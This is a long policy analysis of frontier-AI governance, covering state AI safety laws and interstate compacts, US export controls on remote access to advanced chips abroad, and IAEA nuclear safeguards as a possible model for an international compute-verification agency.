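Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so one state's rule can affect the whole country. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models users in those states can access, in effect every major developer in the world. About a fifth of Americans live in the three states, and several of the largest developers are headquartered in California.

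The Constitution limits this reach even where Congress has passed no law. Courts strike down state rules that discriminate against businesses from other states, or whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds their local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs bred in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to strike down the law merely because it made those farms change their methods. The ruling helps the AI laws, which treat local and outside developers alike.

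A state's legal position would be weaker if it regulated a model with no connection to its territory. New York's act applies only to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this limit may help the act survive legal challenges. California's law has no such clause. If a company trained a model in Texas and offered it in New York, New York could demand incident reports but could not send inspectors into the Texas data centre without the company's consent or help from Texas.

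### A joint office under an interstate compact

States that want to share inspectors can make a compact, a contract between states that each legislature enacts as law. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts, but the Supreme Court applies this requirement only to those that could encroach on federal power. In 1978 it upheld the Multistate Tax Commission, to which Congress had not consented. The commission audits companies for member states that ask it to. Its rules have no force until a state adopts them, and members can leave at any time.

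California, New York and Illinois could probably set up a similar body for AI without federal approval. It could employ one team of model testers and compute analysts, run a single channel for incident reports and recommend a common threshold. Each state's attorney general would still decide whether to sue. Sharing staff would suit a field with few specialists, but a state that neglected its cases would face no penalty.

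If Congress consents, a joint body created by several states can regulate companies directly. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor, which New York and New Jersey created in 1953, licensed companies and workers at the port, ran its own investigations and charged employers for its costs. A compute commission with similar powers could register large training runs and inspect data centres in every member state. Congress can also allow member states to close a facility or market to outsiders, as it did with the radioactive waste compacts.

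Congress can attach conditions to its consent. Neither kind of compact binds a state that stays out, so Texas could keep its data centres outside the commission's authority by not joining. Members can also leave. When New Jersey decided to quit the Waterfront Commission, New York sued, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey because the compact did not address withdrawal. A compute compact would need a written exit rule, perhaps requiring several years' notice.

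### One national law or several state laws

Supporters of a single federal law complain of a patchwork, which describes the many state laws on hiring, deepfakes and consumer protection better than the three on frontier models. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, warned in March 2026 of "50 different state regulatory regimes", according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The three frontier laws are still similar. They share a threshold, a revenue test and most of their definitions, and a company can meet both reporting deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. They could drift apart if California changes its threshold or New York's office writes many new rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes the lawyer Andy Jung, who warned that preemption becomes harder the longer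 Congress waits.

A better argument for federal enforcement is that federal agencies have access to intelligence, weapons scientists and chip export records that a state emergency office lacks. A training run above 10²⁶ operations can also affect every state equally.

States respond that Congress has not acted. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, told reporters that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two of them largely copied it. Federal rules can also disappear quickly, as Biden's reporting order did. Under the June draft, the federal audits and the broadest limits on the states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

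A federal law that regulates the largest training runs directly seems better than three state offices doing the same work, provided that it comes with staff and does not limit enforcement to a single agency. Congress has shared enforcement with states before. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 allows state attorneys general to sue under federal rules but does not require them to, so it raises no commandeering problem. Under a compute law with the same provision, a state could bring a case that the federal agency had neglected.

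## American chip controls applied to data centres in other countries

American export rules can cover every chip in a Malaysian data centre, but the United States cannot send inspectors into it with a warrant or sue its owner in federal court, as it could in Virginia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, therefore works mainly through the companies that supply foreign data centres. On 19 November 2026 it extended this approach from selling chips to renting out their computing power, in an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50).

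### Four years of changing controls

The first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to China. In October 2023 the bureau extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The bureau also began requiring a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau.

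Neither change expressly mentioned rented computing. Afterwards, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent time on them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to manage the whole world's supply with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out its three tiers of countries:

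- Buyers in 18 allied countries could have as many chips as they wanted, unless their parent company was in a country under an American arms embargo.
- The bureau would presumptively refuse licences for China, the other embargoed countries and Macau.
- Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to Washington could get up to twice as much.

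Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of the American Congress. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and did not enforce it in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

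Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, report that the bureau confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that a licence is needed to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Supplying chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore required a licence, though supplying a Malaysian-owned one with Chinese customers might not.

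### The 12 million TPP line

The November rule covers the Malaysian-owned data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

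The rule does not convert the threshold into chips or training runs, but simple arithmetic does. With the H100's TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16), the line is at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% utilisation, the time those chips would need to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is:

10²⁵ ÷ (758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 33.3 million seconds ≈ 386 days

A company renting 758 H100s could not train a frontier model in the usual two to four months, but it could adapt an existing model or run one for many users. The chips would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect, so the bureau has to rely on records to tell whether an operator has crossed the threshold. By National Law Review's calculation, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five of the company's 72-chip racks, are enough to cross it.

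The AI Diffusion Rule was more lenient on small orders, as the table shows. It limited how many chips a customer or country could buy, whereas the new limit applies to how much computing power an operator can rent to particular customers. The figures in the last column are calculated.

| Rule | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: default allocation for a middle-tier country | 790 million | about 49,900 |
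| 2025: small orders per customer per year, no licence needed | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| 2026: computing power rented to companies from restricted countries | 12 million | about 758 |

The rule adds up capacity at linked data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as a single pool, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing chips among them. Four linked sites that each rent 200 H100s to Chinese companies together provide about 12.7 million TPP. The total also includes indirect access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a user in a restricted one.

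The bureau applies a second test, based on its reading of the 2023 phrase "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company. Those 600 chips have a TPP of only 9.5 million, but they provide 60% of the site's computing power, so the older control applies. If a site with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the company, the company uses only 10% of the site, but the new control applies because those 1,000 chips have a TPP of 15.8 million.

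The only exemption is for computing used solely by systems that rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, and the exporter must report the arrangement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing to companies from restricted countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

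### Sellers as inspectors

Since American officials cannot search a Malaysian data centre, the rule makes the seller ask the questions. A sale of chips now works roughly like this:

1. The seller asks the data centre how it checks its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls any of them.
2. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.
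3. The seller keeps records of the answers and must be able to show them to the bureau.
4. The seller tells the buyer that some later changes of use will need American permission.
5. If the data centre later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries, the bureau counts the change as a new transfer of the chips. The operator needs a licence for it even if another company imported them.

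The first four steps put duties on companies that usually have staff, assets or customers in the United States. The bureau has shown that it can punish such companies. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, cited settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials and $95 million with the software company Cadence at a congressional hearing in 2026. A chip seller therefore has good reason to question its customers. Without the presumption, it could protect itself by not asking.

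The presumption helps when a customer withholds information, but does little when the customer lies. The seller gets its information from a customer that wants the chips, and it loses a sale if it is too suspicious. It also has less contact with the data centre after delivery, when the data centre's own customers may change.

Step 5 is harder to enforce against a foreign operator with no American assets. The United States can stop it from buying more chips, but cannot easily make it disconnect a customer from the chips it has. Losing access to new chips matters most to an operator that plans to expand and least to one that has all the hardware it wants, although even that operator will eventually need spare parts and newer chips.

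Peters wants larger penalties, perhaps starting at four times the value of an illegal transaction. The maximum civil penalty is now generally twice the value. Suppose, for illustration, that a smuggler's profit on each shipment is 30% of its value. If the fine is the only consequence of being caught, a fine of twice the value deters the smuggler only when the chance of paying it is above 15%. At four times the value, the chance only needs to be above 7.5%. Larger fines can make up for having few inspectors if someone can collect them.

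### Licences for five countries

The bureau separately requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the supplier must send the bureau a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report lists the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The bureau could use these reports to keep a running count of the chips going to American-owned data centres in the five countries, and licence applications would cover much of the rest, but the reports do not show whether the chips stay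 there.

When the bureau decides on a licence, it also considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A government can therefore improve its data centres' chances of getting a licence by policing them. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a government knew that security commitments could double its chip allocation. Now it has to guess how much cooperation will satisfy the bureau.

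The United Arab Emirates has obtained better terms. The bureau presumes it will approve exports there under a July 2026 rule giving the country "enhanced favorable treatment", and transactions involving only certain pre-approved companies need no licence.

### What host governments still have to do

American officials can see what an exporter declares when a shipment leaves the United States, but only local customs officers can open a crate that leaves Malaysia by road or sea. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for exports and transshipments of advanced AI chips of American origin. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI), according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Inspectors could compare the two figures. A site that declares 758 H100s but draws five megawatts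 probably has other chips or a very inefficient cooling system, and an inspector could visit to find out which. Neither figure identifies the site's customers, so Malaysia would need further records to check compliance with the American rule.

Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at the 2026 hearing that the bureau had "only 11 export control officers" conducting end-use checks overseas. These officers cover all the goods the bureau controls, not just chips. Peters agreed that he needed more agents, analysts and officers abroad. Host governments would still have to admit any additional officers. Chips that report their own location might reduce the number of visits, but someone would still have to investigate suspicious reports.

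The bureau can put pressure on a government that blocks these checks. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) reports that, under a policy adopted in October 2022, the bureau can add companies in a country to the Entity List if the government there persistently fails to cooperate. China allowed a number of overdue checks in the following weeks, and that December the bureau removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of buyers it had been unable to verify. The policy punishes companies for what their government does, but it worked quickly at first. In 2026 members of Congress were again asking about long delays in China, though Peters told them he knew of no lengthy obstruction so far.

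Peters said that people were smuggling chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes largely from market reports and the cases that investigators happen to find.

American prosecutors can charge and try people who are in the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty after illegally exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. When the suspects are abroad, the United States must seek their extradition or rely on local prosecutors, who enforce local law. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about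 who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. A Singaporean minister said the same month that his country was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but prosecutors could still act because lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore.

The seller's records show who bought the chips, but a data centre's contracts, customer accounts and usage logs are usually in the host country. The operator may hand them over voluntarily to keep its supplier. If it refuses, a local court or agency has to order disclosure.

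### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, shows how long enforcement can take even when the host government helps. It grew out of a Chinese gaming company and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

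In 2024, American authorities began investigating possible export violations. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Also in June 2025, American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed an executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026).

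The bureau added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. It listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time, including one owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by American export rules, and the bureau will normally refuse. In its notice, the bureau cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Singapore's own investigation continues.

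The Entity List is useful abroad because its low standard of proof lets the bureau act on a risk without the evidence a criminal court would require. That makes the delay in listing Megaspeed harder to excuse. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, and that Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. The listing came after weeks of news coverage of the ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing mainly affected other suppliers, as well as parts and software for the hardware Megaspeed already had.

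There is also some disagreement about which chips the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the listing omits a footnote that normally extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. A spokesman for the bureau replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

### Trade penalties for tolerating evasion

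The November rule also contains a warning to governments that the Commerce Department will look out for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA. The early American Congress had no such power over commerce to use against a foreign government. A country that exports heavily to the United States could lose far more from a tariff than its data centres earn from Chinese customers.

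For the same reason, the threat is hard to carry out. Restricting Malaysian imports would hurt furniture makers and rubber-glove factories that have nothing to do with AI. It would also hurt American electronics companies, because Malaysian plants package and test a large share of the world's chips. A Malaysian official might reasonably conclude that the United States would not do this over a few hundred rented H100s. Listing a particular data centre would do the United States much less harm, so it is a more credible threat.

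Washington would also have to decide what counts as tolerating evasion. A government may have good laws but only a handful of people who can tell an AI server from an ordinary one. Before threatening a country's trade, the United States could publish what it expects, such as a permit system, prompt consent to end-use checks and a named office that answers requests for records. This would make it easier to tell whether a government was unable or unwilling to cooperate.

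### Whether the bureau may regulate rented computing

The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends the user none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to cloud services. Its support for the bill, which has not become law, suggests that the bureau once thought it needed new powers.

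The bureau can argue that it regulates the chips and not the service. American-controlled chips stay under its rules after export, and those rules have long treated a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer that may need a licence. On this view, renting the chips to a Chinese company is a change of use. The argument is fairly strong for a chip sold after November 2026 to a buyer who knows the condition, but weaker for existing data centres. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for those centres would lift.

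The bureau's weakest claim is that the 50% test has applied since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about past arrangements "contestable". Many companies had reasonably read "for an entity" as referring to whoever received the chips, and the bureau now tells those in violation to report themselves. A foreign operator that does so admits to something it may have thought was legal, and the bureau has not promised leniency in return.

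A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a company would probably have to argue that the bureau had plainly exceeded its powers, or wait until the bureau penalised it. Many companies would rather comply than lose access to Nvidia's chips.

### Sovereignty, cost and sales to China

A Malaysian company that rents computing to a Chinese customer may need the US government's permission even if it obeys every Malaysian law. It must also give a foreign supplier information about its customers' owners, which could reach a foreign government. Malaysian voters had no say in these requirements. The American reply is that nobody has to buy American-designed chips and that a seller may attach conditions. That is a fair answer for new purchases, but less so for companies that bought their chips before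 the conditions existed.

The unequal treatment of companies is harder to defend. In the five countries, a local cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor can import if it files a monthly report. The distinction makes some sense for enforcement, because American courts can reach the competitor's parent company. But it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, which host governments may suspect was the purpose. The rule also does not cover computing that Chinese companies rent from data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review observes, although American officials could supervise those data centres most easily.

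Private companies bear much of the cost. The bureau, which had about $191 million in funding in fiscal year 2025, now relies on them for thousands of customer checks that it doesn't pay for. A large cloud provider can hire compliance staff, while a small operator may turn away customers whose ownership is complicated. The rule can also hurt companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that lets foundries make advanced chips for them without a licence, so they face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them individually.

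The Bureau of Industry and Security will have to enforce the rule, but the rule's authorship raises doubts about how firmly it will do so. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

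The most damaging objection is that the United States may now license direct sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. The bureau now reviews these exports case by case, subject to conditions. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. The bureau could therefore approve the sale of 1,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai but refuse a licence for a Malaysian data centre that wants to rent 1,000 H200s to the same company.

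If the aim is to limit Chinese computing power, selling chips to China is riskier than renting out access to them abroad, because an operator in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer, while American officials cannot switch off a data centre in Shanghai. For the H200, American officials are asking Malaysia and Singapore to spend money and turn away business to stop Chinese companies from using a chip that the United States may itself sell them. The policy is more consistent for newer chips such as the B200, which the January change does not cover.

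## Nuclear inspections by an agency that cannot punish

American export officers can check a chip abroad only if the host government lets them in. Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have an advantage, because about 190 states have agreed in advance to admit them. The IAEA can report a state that breaks the rules, but it cannot fine the state or cut off its trade.

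People who want an international body for AI often name the IAEA as their model. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes an institution "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the agency. Sastry and colleagues regard nuclear controls as a proof of concept for governing a sought-after technology worldwide, and note that there has never been an act of nuclear terrorism. Some of this enthusiasm rests on a misreading of the agency's powers. It can't veto anything a government does with its uranium, although *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "institutional embodiment of veto power".

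### Accounts, seals and visits

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise never to build nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Each must also sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material. The agreement works like this:

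1. The state sets up a national office to keep accounts of the material, including material that private companies own.
2. It declares its opening stock and gives the agency the design of each plant.
3. Operators report to the national office whenever material arrives, leaves or changes form, and the office reports to the agency.
4. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and check the seals and cameras that they left on earlier visits.

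Inspectors then test whether the accounts balance:

**unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock**

A plant that starts the year with 900 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg should have 950 kg left. If inspectors measure 940 kg, the missing 10 kg could be due to theft or an error in the scales. The agency compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

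In 2025 IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 locations, an average of about ten days each, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

Accounts of declared material reveal little about undeclared material, so since 1997 the agency has offered states an Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and some of its research. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that pick up microscopic particles of uranium. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but accepting one is voluntary. Iran signed in 2003, never ratified, and stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

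### Who pays for the inspectors

The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and just under 40% of it goes to verification. If verification gets about €160 million, each day in the field costs around €11,000, including the cost of laboratories, cameras and analysts.

Members' contributions to the agency depend mainly on national income, and the United States pays about a quarter. Declaring more uranium does not raise a state's bill, so states do not have the incentive to under-report that a levy on each member's chips would create.

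A member loses its vote once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. In September 2026 one of the 35 governments on the agency's board could not vote on Iran because it was in arrears, according to The Siasat Daily's *IAEA refers Iran to UN Security Council for 1st time*. The rule costs nothing to enforce, but it doesn't bring in the money. The United States usually pays late in the calendar year because its budget year starts in October, and until it pays, the agency has to rely on other contributions and a small reserve. Members can also underfund the agency while paying on time. From the mid-1980s until 2003 they allowed its safeguards budget almost no real growth, although the amount of material under inspection kept rising.

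### From an inspector's finding to a penalty

A suspected breach passes through several hands, and it can stall with any of them:

1. Inspectors report to the director general. A state can hold them up by refusing access, although the refusal may itself break its agreement.
2. The director general informs the Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments. A simple majority of those voting is enough to find a state in non-compliance, and nobody has a veto.
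3. The Board tells the state to correct the breach. It can also withdraw the agency's technical help.
4. The Board reports the state to the UN Security Council.
5. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. This takes nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision. They are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.
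6. Each government applies the sanctions through its own customs officers, banks and courts.

At step 4, politics can delay a case even though the agency's statute appears to make reporting mandatory. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that under Article XII.C the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but that it put off reporting Iran three times. Article XII.C sets no deadline. The standard safeguards agreement is even less strict, since it says only that the Board "may" report a state when the agency cannot verify that its material remains in peaceful use.

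The veto at step 5 applies only to substantive decisions, not procedural ones. On 17 September 2026, eleven Council members voted to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran and two abstained, but the proposal failed because Russia and China voted against it. On 27 October the Council split the same way over whether to hold a meeting about Iran, and the meeting went ahead because the vote was procedural.

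### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s without reporting a violation. During those years Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors visited regularly.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to give up its nuclear weapons work and submit to much more intrusive inspections. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July, and over the next few years the agency removed the weapons-grade material and destroyed the main facilities. Inspectors had missed the programme while they depended on Iraqi declarations and uncovered it once the defeated government could no longer keep them out,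 an advantage that an AI agency could not expect to have.

The opposite happened later in Iraq. In March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search afterwards confirmed the inspectors' finding.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Part of any plutonium slowly decays into americium, so a laboratory can estimate when the plutonium was separated. The agency's samples indicated several operations. In February 1993, inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

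The Board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty, because China opposed sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactor programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

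The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The Board reported the country to the Council again, with no more success. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

Within a year of North Korea's first declaration, inspectors had caught a false one. North Korea gained time because its neighbours and the great powers did not act. The NPT's exit clause also helped, because a state can leave on three months' notice and keep the reactors and material it built up as a member.

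### Iran since 2006

The Board first reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, over an investigation into undeclared activities. Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, and from December the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began breaking the deal's limits the following year.

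In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, as Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* recounts, and the United States joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Its last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kg, of which up to 60% was uranium-235:

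440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

That would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

**The return of UN sanctions.** Under the 2015 deal, if a party complained that Iran had seriously broken its terms, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

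The device got sanctions past the veto but could not make every government apply them. Russia and China maintain that the complaint was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries rejected all eight candidates for the expert panel, and that the Council's Iran sanctions committee could not work because it had no chair. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States now wants a monitoring group outside the UN. Western governments and their partners set up a similar group for North Korea after Russia ended the UN panel in 2024.

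The IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the second time on 9 September 2026, 20 years after the first referral. Twenty-three governments voted in favour, up from the 19 that, according to Radio Farda, had voted to press Iran in November 2025. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight governments abstained. The Arms Control Association considers it unlikely that the Council will act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

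In mid-November 2026, inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power reactor. The agency wrote in its 13 November report that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Five days later, director general Rafael Grossi said the agency did not know where the material was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency had been unable to track the uranium for about 18 months, although it aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month. A failure to verify does not prove that Iran has diverted anything, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes.

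The agency does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

Iran's arguments deserve more attention than the votes suggest. In a note carried by Mehr News Agency, its mission in Vienna points out that the safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime. Its ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". A deputy foreign minister suspects that inspections would show the United States how well its bombs had worked. A second war began on 28 February 2026, a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The timing doesn't prove that the agency's findings caused either attack, and damage to a site doesn't excuse withholding written information about the uranium. But a government that expects to be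 bombed has a real reason to keep inspectors away. Governments could keep AI inspectors away for the same reason if an agency's register of data centres also served as a list of targets.

### Missed programmes and missed chances to act

The agency's clearest detection failure was in Iraq before 1991, and the Additional Protocol was largely a response to it. In North Korea the agency detected the violation, but the governments on the Council did not impose a penalty. Iran now combines both problems, because the agency can't see the material and no government with the power to restore access has managed to do so.

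The time between a referral and sanctions has varied enormously:

| Report to the Council | Next Council resolution on the case | Time until sanctions over the nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | August 1991, demanding full access | Already under sanctions |
| North Korea, April 1993 | May 1993, asking it to stay in the NPT | 13½ years |
| North Korea, February 2003 | July 2006, after missile tests | 3 years 8 months |
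| Iran, February 2006 | July 2006, demanding a halt to enrichment | About 10 months |
| Iran, September 2026 | None by mid-November 2026 | Sanctions had already returned in 2025 |

The strength of the evidence does not explain these differences. In 1993 the agency had laboratory results that contradicted North Korea's declaration, and the Council still imposed nothing. Russia and China were willing to vote for sanctions on Iran in 2006 but not in 2026. Better inspection technology would have changed little in either case.

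### Counting chips as if they were uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip that processes data to a centrifuge that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. In some respects chips should be easier to control. Each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company dominates some steps in chip production. Chips also come in whole units. A data centre that starts with 10,000, receives 2,000 and sends away 700 should have 11,300, and it could not attribute a discrepancy to measurement error.

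A compute agency could also start with far fewer governments than the IAEA, which drew conclusions about 179 states in 2025. Gomes cites research that found graphics processors in public cloud facilities in only 30 countries.

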